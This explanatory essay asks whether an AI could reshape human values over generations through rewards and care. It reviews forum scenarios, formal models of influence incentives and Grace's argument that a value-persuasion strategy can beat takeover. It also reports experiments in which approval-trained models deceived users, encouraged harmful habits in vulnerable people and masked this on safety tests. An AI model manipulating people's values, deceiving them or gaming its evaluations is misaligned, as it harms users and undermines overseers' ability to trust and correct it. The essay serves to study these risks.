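# Could an AI Shape Human Values Over Generations Through Incentives and Care?

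## The scenario and the claims it depends on

Value shaping by artificial intelligence (AI) is a hypothetical process in which a powerful AI system gradually changes what people want and how they live over decades or centuries. It does this by rewarding people and looking after them, with little or no force. People stay alive and comfortable, and may well approve of what is happening to them. Popular accounts of dangerous AI, by contrast, often begin with a machine that becomes conscious and turns on its creators, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes.

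Suppose an AI, or a group of AI systems acting to the same effect, manages most of a country's economy. It pays every adult an income, treats their illnesses, keeps them company in the evenings and teaches their children. A steering AI is a system with this much influence over how most people live. Over three generations, people's lives change without anyone ordering it. The first generation remembers life before the AI and thinks of it as a good service. Their children learn to read from it and bring it their quarrels, which it settles before anyone comes to blows. The grandchildren have never met an adult who managed without it. They are calmer than their grandparents were and consult it before most decisions. Fewer of them want children, since good company is easy to find and raising a child is hard work.

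No AI system holds such a position in 2026. The scenario is a conjecture about where a much heavier reliance on AI could lead.

### Where the idea comes from

The most complete versions of the scenario are speculative essays on internet forums. None of the three below reports an experiment or estimates the probability of its scenario.

The mildest is *A gentle apocalypse*, posted on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI. It mainly assumes that AI becomes self-sufficient in parts of the economy, finding its own raw materials and building, repairing and improving itself. People then have their basic needs met without working. *A gentle apocalypse* argues that they probably won't need each other for friendship, art or sex either, since video games already give players a cause to fight for and comrades to trust, some of whom may be bots. Each person ends up in a private paradise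 where other people, with needs of their own, seem tiresome. The thought that they ought to have children carries little weight. A few communities may limit the AI they allow. Everywhere else, people die out peacefully and happily, leaving behind an AI that has absorbed human knowledge and values much as a child does.

The first reader to reply doubted that such an AI would carry on human values in any strong way, and added that by the same reasoning no genocide would have mattered, since somebody's children always carried on. Another commenter said the essay mangled several scenarios together. This commenter argued that many people will still want children, and that robots that change nappies might encourage more of them to become parents. The author replied that he pictured AI as a statistical model with no interests or intentions, and that people in his story were too happily occupied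 to reproduce, which he called "a certain carelessness". In this version, then, no person or machine intends the outcome.

The second essay, *Living with AGI* (funnyfranco, 2025), was posted on 24 March 2025 and signed "A. Nobody". It asks how people could survive alongside an artificial general intelligence (AGI), here a superintelligent system devoted to a single goal, and answers that the AGI could plan to keep them as caretakers. If a severe solar flare or an electromagnetic pulse disabled its machines, a small human population could repair them. The AGI would keep that population small because fewer people use fewer resources and are easier to predict. It would keep them happy because discontented people might resist, and because people who see the AGI as their only source of comfort will work to preserve it. It would prefer to condition them through their surroundings and culture, since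 altering their genes might damage the ability to improvise that makes them useful. After a few generations, nobody would know of any other way to live, and people would police themselves.

According to A. Nobody, this arrangement has one weak point, which is children. The AGI could try to suppress the wish for them with drugs, hand reproduction over to artificial wombs, or grant permission to have a child as a reward for loyal service. Each remedy creates its own problems, such as envy among those refused, and past attempts to control reproduction have bred resentment. In a closing disclaimer, the author expects an AGI to kill everyone, calls the essay highly speculative, and admits to not "genuinely" accepting the premise it reasons from.

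The first reply to A. Nobody was friendlier than the one on LessWrong, but it challenged the central assumption. It argued that sealed machines with plenty of spares might make a better backup than people, and that people whom an AGI had made obedient enough to be safe might no longer be able to improvise in an emergency, which was the reason for keeping them. The second point is a difficulty for any version of the scenario in which the AI needs capable people. It has much less force if the AI merely tolerates them or pursues their comfort for its own sake.

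*Are we the Wolves now?* compares the human future with the history of dogs. People bred wolves into golden retrievers, and a dominant AI might likewise breed humans to be agreeable, placid and slow to rebel. The AI could begin by nudging people with preferred traits towards each other, and later introduce genetic changes presented as disease prevention. Because selective breeding works on genes, this scenario needs a different kind of evidence from one in which an AI changes upbringing or rewards. The essay also asks whether the result would be bad, since the bred humans might suffer far less than people do now. The first commenter largely agreed with the essay, claimed that modern society has already domesticated people, and asked whether an AI had written the post.

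The three stories are easy to confuse, especially on births. In *A gentle apocalypse*, people lose interest in having children, while A. Nobody's caretakers may still want children but face a limit. Only the loss of interest is a change in values, because a limit restricts people who still want children, however kindly the AI administers it. A writer in the magazine Mother Jones describes a future close to that of *A gentle apocalypse*, in which robots become better companions and sexual partners than humans, people produce babies artificially for a while and then stop bothering, and the species dies out about a hundred years later.

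Academic work has raised a similar worry. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned of "human enfeeblement", in which people hand so much work to machines that they lose the knowledge needed to run their own civilisation. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, argues that people could lose something more basic, the capacity to care about anything. Rousse treats caring as a set of skills that need practice, including noticing what matters, putting it into words, committing to it without guarantees, and keeping promises to other people. An AI that drafts every message and picks the best option in advance removes the occasions to practise them. Rousse calls this catering, and contrasts it with care that helps people become able to choose and act for themselves.

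Rousse's argument is philosophical and offers no measurements, but it adds a possible outcome to the scenario. The forum essays mostly describe scenarios in which people end up with different values. If Rousse is right that people form their values through these same practices, an AI could also change a society without teaching it anything, by leaving its members with few strong values of any kind.

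### Misaligned and unaccountable

A steering AI could be misaligned, unaccountable, or both. It is misaligned if it pursues aims that differ from what the people affected want, or would want on informed reflection. It is unaccountable if those people cannot inspect, challenge and correct it.

| | People affected can inspect, challenge and correct it | People affected cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Its aims match what they want, or would want on reflection | A health adviser that a town is glad to have, and that the elected council can audit and switch off | A caretaker AI that gives people what they would choose on reflection, but that nobody can examine or stop |
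| Its aims differ (misaligned) | A companion app that pursues hours of use and keeps lonely people at home, until a regulator examines it and orders a change | An AI that faithfully serves a few rulers whom nobody can remove, and makes everyone else docile for the rulers' benefit |

The AI in the bottom-right example counts as misaligned because the definition above refers to the people affected, most of whom are not its owners. Many engineers would call it aligned, since it does exactly what its owners intend. Sienicki and Sienicki make a related distinction between a system that pursues the wrong goals by itself and harmful human use, which can begin with a system working exactly as intended. The two problems need different remedies, since better training would do nothing about the rulers in this example.

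People living in either of the two unaccountable cases would also find it hard to tell which one they were in. Both populations might be calm and grateful, and neither could inspect the system to find out.

Without the words "on informed reflection", the definition would refer only to what people want. A misaligned AI could then become aligned by changing people until they wanted whatever it was already doing, and its success would erase the evidence that it had been misaligned. Including reflection in the definition rules this out, but it sets a standard that is much harder to check than a survey answer.

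A system can also move from the left column to the right. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a sequence in which people hand consequential decisions to AI, gradually lose their own agency, and finally have no realistic way to get it back. They call the end state permanent human disempowerment and note that people could still survive and prosper materially in it. The slow route there is usually called gradual disempowerment. However much work they delegate, people stay in the left column as long as they keep the right to decide, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

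### The argument in steps

Stripped of its scenery, the scenario rests on four claims about what would happen:

1. A steering AI has a motive to shape people's values, or is under pressure to do so.
2. It has means of shaping them that work.
3. The changes outlast the people first affected.
4. People accept the changes, or at least do not stop them.

Therefore later generations largely hold the values the AI favours.

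A moral claim stands apart from these:

5. This outcome would be bad.

The values an AI "favours" are any under which it does well by its own objective, whether or not it wants anything. The argument can therefore include the AI in *A gentle apocalypse*, which has no wants.

Any of the five claims can fail while the others hold. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step in a catastrophe argument needs its own support, and that evidence for one step does not automatically support the rest. A reader who gives each of the first four claims an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about 41%. That is far from negligible, but it is much lower than the confidence a smoothly told story tends to produce. If any claim fails, so does this argument, although people's values might still change for other reasons.

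The first claim could fail if AI systems have no desire for control. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) traces the drive to dominate to natural selection, in which organisms compete for resources. Developers and users select AI for being useful and pleasing, which on this view produces flattery and no wish to rule. This is a fair objection to A. Nobody's scheming caretaker, but it weakens the claim about pressure less, since a system that people select for pleasing them may change them while pleasing them. The same paper warns that a flattering AI can confirm people in unhealthy attitudes and make them more extreme, though confirming someone's outlook falls short of replacing it. The claim could also fail for a reason raised in Live Science's *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an article on a book by the writer Gregory Stock. If people already serve a superintelligence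 well, it has no need to enslave them and perhaps little reason to remake them.

On the second claim, *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) cites research in which people's self-image drifted, without their noticing, towards the personality of the chatbot they were talking to. The finding is suggestive about individual users, but a person can come to see themselves as more outgoing, for example, without changing any of their moral convictions.

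The third claim needs children to take up what their parents learned from the AI, or to learn it from the AI themselves. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) gives a reason to take the second route seriously. People grow up around a system as well as reacting to it, as students do when they develop their habits of thought with an AI tutor. The usual measures of what a person and an AI achieve together would miss this slow change. This is still an argument about what could accumulate, since no one has observed a generation raised this way through to old age. A. Nobody, who believes a few generations would be enough, also lists ways the conditioning could break down, including a disaster that cuts people off from the AI long enough for them to start asking questions.

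Acceptance, the fourth claim, could come from contentment or from dependence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a forecast by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo in which losing access to an advanced AI feels to some users like losing their laptop and their best friend at once. Such users might keep a system they had come to distrust. They might also refuse particular demands, and by A. Nobody's account they would be most likely to refuse a limit on children.

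An AI that steered human values but still needed human engineers would have reason to favour values that include having children. According to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), an AI population that depends entirely on the people who maintain it is limited by their survival, while a sufficiently autonomous one can keep expanding as humans decline. *A gentle apocalypse* avoids this constraint by assuming that the AI is self-sufficient from the start, and much of its ending depends on that assumption.

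A reader can accept the first four claims and reject the fifth. *Are we the Wolves now?* leans toward this position when it asks what would be wrong with descendants who are healthier and less distressed. Rousse answers that a comfortable life in which nothing much matters is a poor one. Another answer is that the AI would dominate people, meaning that it could interfere in their choices at will. This objection would apply even if the AI never used that power and everyone under it were happy.

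## What it means to shape a person's values

The argument's first four claims are all about changed values, but a changed decision is weak evidence of a changed value. A value is a lasting standard that a person uses to judge outcomes and ways of living, and most influence does not change those standards. A tax on petrol makes people drive less, but few of them come to think worse of driving.

### Five ways to influence one decision

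Suppose Ines, who is 31 and lives under a steering AI, decides not to have children. The AI could have played any of five parts in her decision.

- It satisfied a preference. Ines made up her mind years ago, and the AI arranged contraception when she asked for it.
- It informed a preference. She believed that a disease in her family could not reach her children. The AI told her, correctly, that each child would have a one in two chance of inheriting it.
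- It changed her options. The AI pays a larger income to adults without children. Ines would still like a child, but she takes the money.
- It persuaded her. Over several evenings it argued that her research matters more to her than anything else and that she would resent the interruptions. She reached a new conclusion from things she already cared about.
- It changed the standard by which she judges. The AI has kept her company for ten years. She used to judge a life by the people in it, and now she judges it by how calm it is.

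Only the change in Ines's standard is value shaping. A rough test is whether she would change her mind back if the old facts, options and arguments were restored. If she stopped wanting a child because of the diagnosis, the bonus or the AI's argument, she might well want one again if the diagnosis turned out to be wrong, the bonus ended or a friend answered the argument. If her standard has changed, she can have all of that reversed and still not want one.

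The test works less well over long periods, because one kind of influence can turn into another. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, define a preference as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that makes a person like or dislike something, so the term covers values as well as whims. In their framework, preference and behaviour cause each other. People's physical and social surroundings also matter, as do their skills, since people tend to like what they find easy. If Ines takes the bonus and builds a childless life around it, her standards may change to match. Behaviour-change practitioners often defend their methods by saying that they only influence behaviour and leave every option open. Franklin and colleagues object that this defence overlooks the preferences that new behaviour creates.

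Some changes also go deeper than others. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) sorts preferences into four layers: short-term wants, goals that are means to something else, identity, and abstract values. For Ines, these might be wanting a quiet evening, saving for a larger flat, seeing herself as a future mother, and believing that family matters. An AI that offers her one quiet evening hardly affects the deeper layers, but ten years of such evenings could change them.

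Her choice looks the same from outside in all five cases, which is a problem for any system that learns from choices. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), developers who train models on people's preferences use those preferences as a substitute for values. They rely on revealed preference, an assumption from economics that what people do shows what they value. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that this inference weakens once an AI can alter how strong a preference is, how it ranks against others, or what seems feasible. What people buy or spend time on is then no longer independent evidence that they are better off.

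*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in real conversations with language models and sets out criteria for deciding when an AI has distorted a user's value judgments. The criteria exclude cases where the AI helps users put into words values they already held, where users explore a viewpoint without adopting it, and where users' values shift because a factual mistake was corrected. They also require the distortion to come from the AI's influence within that conversation. That last requirement is sensible for labelling chats, but it would probably miss what happened to Ines, since no single evening in those ten years changed her standard.

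### Permissible change and manipulation

People's values often change without anyone wronging them. Franklin and colleagues therefore distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation, and they use people's preferences about their own preferences to help tell these apart.

People can have two kinds of preferences about their own preferences. A meta-preference is about which preferences to have. Someone may notice racist reactions in himself and wish he did not have them, and Ines may wish that she wanted children. A preference-change preference is about how preferences form. Ines might not mind losing interest in children because her work absorbed her, but mind very much if she lost interest because a company had designed a companion to replace children, even though the result would be the same.

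On this account, people have good reason to accept influences that serve their interests, help them towards their own goals and do not manipulate them. Franklin and colleagues take their test of manipulation from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls an influence manipulative if it fails to engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. They also argue against subliminal methods because these leave people unable to understand why they want what they want. Learning and deliberate work on one's own character pass the test, while induced addiction fails.

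They also cite a stricter standard, libertarian paternalism. Its supporters hold that influence is ethical when it avoids coercion and material incentives and guides people towards goals they already have. The steering AI in the scenario avoids coercion, but it pays people and changes their goals.

Meta-preferences do not settle every case, because an AI can shape them too. After ten years, Ines may be calm and glad that something made her calm. Franklin and colleagues note that theories of a person's "idealised" preferences, the ones she would have with full information, enough time and no pressure, already assume that she trusts cool reflection. Some people feel that their truest preferences emerge when they are emotional. An AI that taught people to distrust strong feeling would change what counted as their considered judgment. Franklin and colleagues also think a weak meta-preference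 should not automatically override a strong ordinary desire.

### A model in which the AI can change the reward

Engineers usually describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the AI is in a state *s*, takes an action *a*, moves to a new state *s′* with some probability, and receives a reward *R(s, a, s′)*. The goal of training is to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximizes the expected total reward. The reward function *R* stays fixed throughout.

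In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let the reward function change. They add a variable *θ* for the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person rates events. Each *θ* has its own reward function, so the same event can score well under one and badly under another. The transition rule, *T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)*, gives the probability of the next state and the next *θ* together, so the AI's action can change the world, the person, or both.

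In Carroll and colleagues' simplest example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and as a believer he rates each further exposure at +100. By his original preferences, the AI should never show him such material, even if he became a believer, but by his later preferences it always should. They call a case like this, where no policy is best under both sets of preferences, normatively ambiguous.

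Most readers will side with the original Bob. But if the AI were a piano teacher, and Bob a child who hates practising and later loves it, most would side with the later Bob, though the numbers could be the same. Carroll and colleagues also make the general point that we may not be able to tell from the mathematics of a case which preferences ought to count.

In the model, an AI influences a person if its policy changes the probabilities of the different ways the person's reward function could evolve, compared with a policy of doing nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy under it influences the person.

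### One life scored by different values

The numbers in this example are invented. Left alone, a person lives independently for ten years and rates each year at 6, for a total of 60. If a steering AI shaped her instead, she would have two uncomfortable years, which she would rate at 4 each, followed by eight years of dependence on the AI. With her new values, she would rate each dependent year at 9 and each year of the independent life at only 3. With her old values, she would have rated each dependent year at 2.

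| | Scored by her original values | Scored by the values held in each year | Scored by her new values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent life | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Shaped life | 24 | 80 | 72 or more |

The 80 comes from two years at 4 plus eight years at 9, and the 24 comes from two years at 4 plus eight years at 2. The last figure assumes that she rates the two uncomfortable years at zero or higher under her new values.

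An AI that adds up her ratings as she gives them will shape her, because the shaped life scores 80 and the independent life 60. An AI that uses her original values will leave her alone, because by those values the independent life scores 60 and the shaped life 24. Asking her doesn't settle the matter, because she prefers whichever life produced her values. If she has lived independently, she prefers that life by 60 to 24, and if the AI has shaped her, she prefers the shaped life by at least 72 to 30. She can give either answer honestly and with all the facts.

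Which option scores higher also depends on how many years are counted. Over three years, shaping scores 17 against 18 for independence. Over four years it scores 26 against 24, and after that its lead grows by three points a year. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible switch between them. An AI that maximises ratings as people give them will have an influence incentive once it plans far enough ahead, provided the long-run average rating it could get after the switch is clearly higher than the best average available without it. A system that plans over decades has enough time to make up for two low-scoring years.

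Adding 4s from the old values and 9s from the new ones to get 80 also assumes that a point means the same amount of well-being under both. An AI could raise the total just by making people rate more generously, and no one could detect this from the arithmetic.

### Eight objectives and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could pursue when people's preferences change. The third column below applies each to the invented example.

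| Objective | How it scores a life | Result in the example | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the values held at each moment | Shapes her | Rewards shaping that pays off later |
| Final reward | By the values held at the end | Shapes her | Ignores any earlier objection |
| Initial reward | By the values held at the start | Leaves her alone | Can lock in old values, and can still cause change |
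| Natural shifts reward | By the values she would probably have held without the AI | Leaves her alone | Gives up on improving those values |
| Constrained real-time reward | By the values held at each moment, provided the AI does not alter their course | Leaves her alone | Forbids welcome influence too |
| Myopic reward | By present values, looking one step ahead | Leaves her alone | Misses delayed harm |
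| Privileged reward | By one set of values that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Somebody must choose the set |
| ParetoUD | By every set of values she could come to hold, none of which may rate the AI's policy below inaction | Leaves her alone | Often permits nothing but inaction |

Real-time reward and final reward encourage shaping most directly, and both resemble methods in use. A recommender system trained by reinforcement learning treats each click as a reward from the user as he is at that moment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to turn a language model into a chatbot, raters compare finished answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Carroll and colleagues liken this to final reward because raters judge an answer after it has had its effect. Later experiments on training for user approval examine this incentive directly. Final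 reward is worse for Bob because his first reaction would never enter the score, so the AI would convert him even if it planned only one step ahead.

Scoring by initial values, the seemingly obvious fix, has two weaknesses. First, it can reinforce values that a person would later question. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns its user Charlie's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and would go on encouraging those patterns even if he was bound to question them later. Second, new data may not help, because someone whom the AI has kept from changing may simply restate the old preference.

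The other weakness is that an AI can change a person's values even when its objective doesn't account for such changes. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. An AI that scores outcomes by his initial values pushes him to become one. He comes to hate the life, rating it −10 at every step, but the AI keeps pushing him to continue.

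Myopic reward protects the person in the worked example only because her first year of shaping is unpleasant. If she rated that year at 7, an AI looking one step ahead would start shaping her at once. Carroll and colleagues give clickbait as a real case. It wins attention immediately but erodes trust later, so a system with a short planning horizon has an incentive to use it, which a longer horizon can remove. The early stages of a scenario built on comfort would presumably feel more like clickbait than like the two bad years in the example.

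The constrained and ParetoUD objectives err towards caution. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the constrained version leaves the AI nothing to do. That would make an AI tutor or therapist useless, because its job is to influence people. ParetoUD is more permissive in principle. It rules out any policy that is worse than inaction by the standards of any set of values the person could come to hold. From the remaining policies, it picks one that can't be improved on by the standards of one set of values without doing worse by those of another. ParetoUD should allow an AI to cure someone's migraines, but it rules out shaping her into dependence.

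Kanwal and Tran reply that ParetoUD is nearly trivial, since inaction always qualifies. This slightly overstates the problem, because inaction always meets the first requirement but fails the second if the migraine cure is available. Their practical complaint is still valid, because people who disagree deeply with their possible later selves will agree with them on few actions.

Carroll and colleagues use toy examples and assume that the AI knows every reward function a person could have. Their results show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. Another limitation, directly relevant to value shaping, is that reward functions in the model rate events but have no explicit way to rate a change from one reward function to another. Ines may object to an AI rewriting her standards no matter how pleasant the result, and the scores would not count her objection separately.

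### Whose values should count?

Three ways out appeal to the person's original values, to her informed values, or to the values she would have reached without the AI.

People's original values have the advantage that the AI has not yet influenced them, but an AI permanently bound to the values of a slave-owning society would have protected slavery. The workshop abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* therefore argues that AI systems should avoid both causing illegitimate changes in values and preventing legitimate ones.

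It is also hard to establish what a person's original values were. Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, argues that values are malleable, and a commenter replied that polling people at various ages would largely settle whether values change. But according to *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), if people's moral preferences are unstable over time, answers from a single session may misrepresent them, and only repeated measurement can reveal whether and how they change. Kanwal and Tran add that people often form a preference while answering, so the wording of the question helps shape it.

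Even a perfect record of a person's values could go out of date. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that an AI's own operation changes what value words mean, as when millions of people write with AI and new questions arise about what "honesty" means. New surveys don't fix this if people still answer in the old vocabulary. "Raising a child yourself" might come to mean something different once a machine does the night feeds and the teaching. If Ines had grandchildren, they would have lived with the AI from birth, so there would be no original values to consult.

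Appealing to a person's informed values works well in some cases. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) asks whether an AI should help a man to smoke if he values smoking only because he falsely thinks it harmless. An AI that served his informed values would first tell him that smoking is harmful. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues accept this approach as a partial solution in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), because it works when people's preferences change as a result of learning more about the world or about what they already want.

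They argue that it fails when the values themselves change through drift, an act of will or a transforming experience, or when people adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment. In these cases, the later values are no better informed than the earlier ones. The worked example stays the same even if the person knows every relevant fact throughout, because she makes no mistake at the start or the end. Any definition of misalignment that appeals to informed reflection has the same difficulty, because Ines at 31 and Ines at 41 might both reflect carefully and still disagree about whether the AI is misaligned.

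Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that averaging over a person's earlier and later selves as a compromise requires someone to decide how much each self counts. Suppose the two uncomfortable years also score 4 under the new values. With equal weights, the shaped life scores 52 and the independent life 45. The original values would need about 58% of the weight to reverse the result, but would get only 20% if weight were proportional to years lived. That share would be smaller if the AI changed the person's values faster.

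The third candidate is the no-AI baseline, the values a person would have reached if the AI had done nothing. Under this baseline, the AI is responsible only for the difference it made, not for the person's ordinary growth. Carroll and colleagues define influence using this baseline, but they acknowledge that it is hard to specify in practice and recommend more caution where it is hardest to specify.

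Doing nothing can mean several things. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), which deals with an agent's side effects on its environment, discusses three baselines with close parallels here. Comparing with the starting state would attribute every change in Ines since she was 31 to the AI, including the effects of ordinary ageing. Comparing with a world in which the AI never acted avoids this, but after three generations it means comparing with people who were never born. The paper adopts a stepwise baseline, which is what would happen if the agent did nothing now. This works better for an agent that tidies a room than for one that raises people. Someone who already depends on the AI would suffer if it stopped today, so stopping would look like the harm, and the comparison would leave out all the AI's earlier influence.

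The values people reach without AI are not always worth protecting. Kanwal and Tran argue that comparing an AI's influence with what would have happened without it is useful for limiting manipulation, but fails where people's existing course includes discrimination, addiction or violence. They would let the comparison vary with the setting, so that an AI tutor might be measured against a human tutor. But someone has to choose the comparison, and an unaccountable AI would choose the one used to judge it.

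Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose AI should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant rather than satisfy preferences. Such an assistant admits what it does not know about a person, helps with hard choices without making them, and lets values grow through exploration and reflection without manipulating or restricting them. This fits how people judge human helpers, and it allows for Ines's objection to the route. But the proposal still relies on a distinction between acceptable influence and manipulation, and it leaves society to work out the standards collectively. A society that the AI had already shaped might set standards that suited the AI.

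Later work has made the distinction between legitimate change and undue influence more pressing without settling it. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that a lasting relationship with an AI affects both what people want and how they perceive the AI's conduct. An AI that tries to serve people's preferences therefore also changes those preferences. The paper adds that legitimate change and undue influence remain difficult to tell apart in practice.

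Kanwal and Tran come closest to a formal answer. They would let an AI improve people's well-being only within five constraints. The AI should avoid creating conflict between a person's layers of preference, leave her with a life she endorses, limit how far and how fast it changes her, avoid making her more mistaken about the facts, and keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

The shaped life in the worked example could pass most of these. Kanwal and Tran assess endorsement by the preferences a person has at the end, and by then she endorses her life wholeheartedly. She may have no false beliefs, and her preferences may fit together well after two difficult years. The remaining conditions are the limit on change and the duty to keep options open. That duty applies most strongly when the AI is uncertain about her preferences, but a calm, dependent person may be easy to predict.

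*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* would also require more safeguards as an AI's influence grows, including disclosure, the ability to contest the AI's actions, and reversibility. Withdrawing the AI for a time and seeing whether a person's earlier standards return could partly test reversibility. For Ines the test would have to come early, because if her wish for a child returned at 55, she could probably no longer bear one.

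## Why an AI might shape people instead of forcing them

Whether it is wrong to change someone's standards is a practical question only if an AI would have some reason to change them. An AI might do so as a deliberate strategy, or without a plan, because its training rewards whatever keeps people pleased. Human values might also drift because the economy, the culture and the state no longer depended on people.

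### Changing values on purpose

AI safety researchers often worry about an AI that hides its aims until it is strong enough to seize control. Katja Grace's *Partial value takeover without world takeover* (2024) argues that for many systems this would be a poor plan. People's tastes and customs change all the time, so an AI with unusual values could promote those values by writing essays or making videos. If it talked to billions of people every day, it could quietly treat its values as given in those conversations. Grace imagines an AI that wants things to have red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could design a striped logo for a cause that is likely to catch on, or coin a slang word for whatever happens near such stripes.

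The case for this strategy rests on expected value. Suppose an AI cares about its share of influence over the future, and a failed takeover leaves it with nothing. The table uses invented figures to show each strategy's expected share, which is its chance of success multiplied by the share it would win.

| | Try to take over everything | Change values a little |
|---|---|---|
| An AI somewhat more capable than a person | 0.5% chance of 100% = 0.5% | 50% chance of 2% = 1% |
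| An AI that is close to being able to take over | 20% chance of 100% = 20% | 90% chance of 10% = 9% |

The weaker AI does twice as well by persuading people as by attempting a takeover, while the stronger one does better by attempting a takeover. This fits Grace's claim, which covers systems more powerful than she is but not powerful enough to take over the world. The stronger AI might still prefer persuasion if each extra bit of influence mattered less to it than the last. If a tenth of the future were worth half as much to it as the whole, persuasion would be worth 45% of the maximum to it, and a takeover attempt 20%.

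These calculations assume that influence lasts. Grace suggests that taking over 1% of the world might yield roughly 1% of the future in expectation. She concedes that the holder of a small share could lose everything in a long contest between values, but it could also gain everything.

Her argument works best for shallow changes, as she acknowledges. People who print striped logos because they support the cause still judge their lives by the same standards. An AI would need to change those standards only if its aims depended on how people judged things, for example if it wanted them to be content under its management.

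Grace also doubts that the result has to be bad. At worst, she writes, people could lose everything they value before any AI was close to taking over. But if people enjoy communicating, and an AI gradually alters their symbols to satisfy some obscure urge, both sides may gain. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the stripes are a benign example, but an AI that wanted people to spend all their time making stripes would be a problem. Grace expects an AI with this strategy to be easier to spot than one that lies in wait. That is true of open campaigning, but less true of another method she lists, implying that elites already hold the AI's values.

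A more powerful AI might have no use for people at all. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that flourishing people are rarely the most efficient solution to any problem, so a superintelligence would keep them only if it cared specifically about people flourishing. An AI with a vaguer liking for humans would probably alter them to suit its other preferences, much as conservationists might rid nature of mosquitoes that kill children. The page also describes an AI that lets humanity change but steers the change towards its own odd preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as an illustration and do not expect it to happen.

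If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, deliberate shaping makes sense only for an AI that still needs people's cooperation or cares about them in some distorted way. An AI might need cooperation for years, while people still run the power stations, but probably not for several generations if AI keeps improving. Distorted care could last much longer, although Yudkowsky and Soares think it is unlikely to develop.

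A plan that takes generations also needs an AI that can stick to it. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* assumes a gentle start, with fairly well-meaning AIs, strong defences and a protected zone around the Earth. But digital minds are easy to copy and modify, and some lineages will grab whatever resources they can. Once the solar system's untapped resources run out, those lineages outcompete the others. The essay guesses that most biological humans would die or die out within 10 to 80 years, and calls even 80 very unrealistic. On this reasoning, an AI that used resources to patiently cultivate human contentment would lose to one that didn't.

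The essay acknowledges that AIs could foresee this and agree to prevent it, provided they did so while the AIs that cared about anything subtle were still dominant. Such a coalition could carry out a plan for generations. The essay describes its whole argument as very uncertain.

### Changing people without a plan

Competition does less to prevent unplanned shaping, and may even encourage it, because companies competing for users have reason to train their systems on what users respond to. As the changing-reward model showed, the objective alone can give a system an incentive to influence people. A system scored on approval can raise its score by serving people better, exploiting their weaknesses, or shaping their values so that they are easier to please.

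Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how training on approval changes a language model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play its users and rate its replies. Each round of training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

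Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In conversations resembling therapy, users who wanted to take drugs or steal gave high ratings for encouragement, and the model learned to encourage them. A booking assistant learned to claim that a booking had gone through when its booking tool had failed. When users were unsure about trying something harmful, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In political conversations, it learned to agree with even the most extreme opinions.

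In a second version of the therapy setting, only 2% of the simulated users were gullible or overdependent enough to reward harmful replies. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity were no different from the original model's.

The remedies helped only partly. Safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but they made the model look safer on tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead.

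When the therapy model wrote out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. Williams and colleagues caution that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answers. The result still suggests that an AI's explanation of why it is looking after people would be poor evidence of what it is doing.

These experiments show exploitation more clearly than value shaping. The conversations lasted one or two turns, and the researchers did not measure whether the simulated users' standards changed. When they tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They attribute this to their training method and predict that better methods would make manipulation more effective.

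The effects of such training have so far looked milder with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly on heart reactions, which users leave on about 0.1% of its messages. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more hearts than the version that ignored them. Its tone became bubblier, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Optimizing too strongly for hearts also produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often leave a heart as they sign off.

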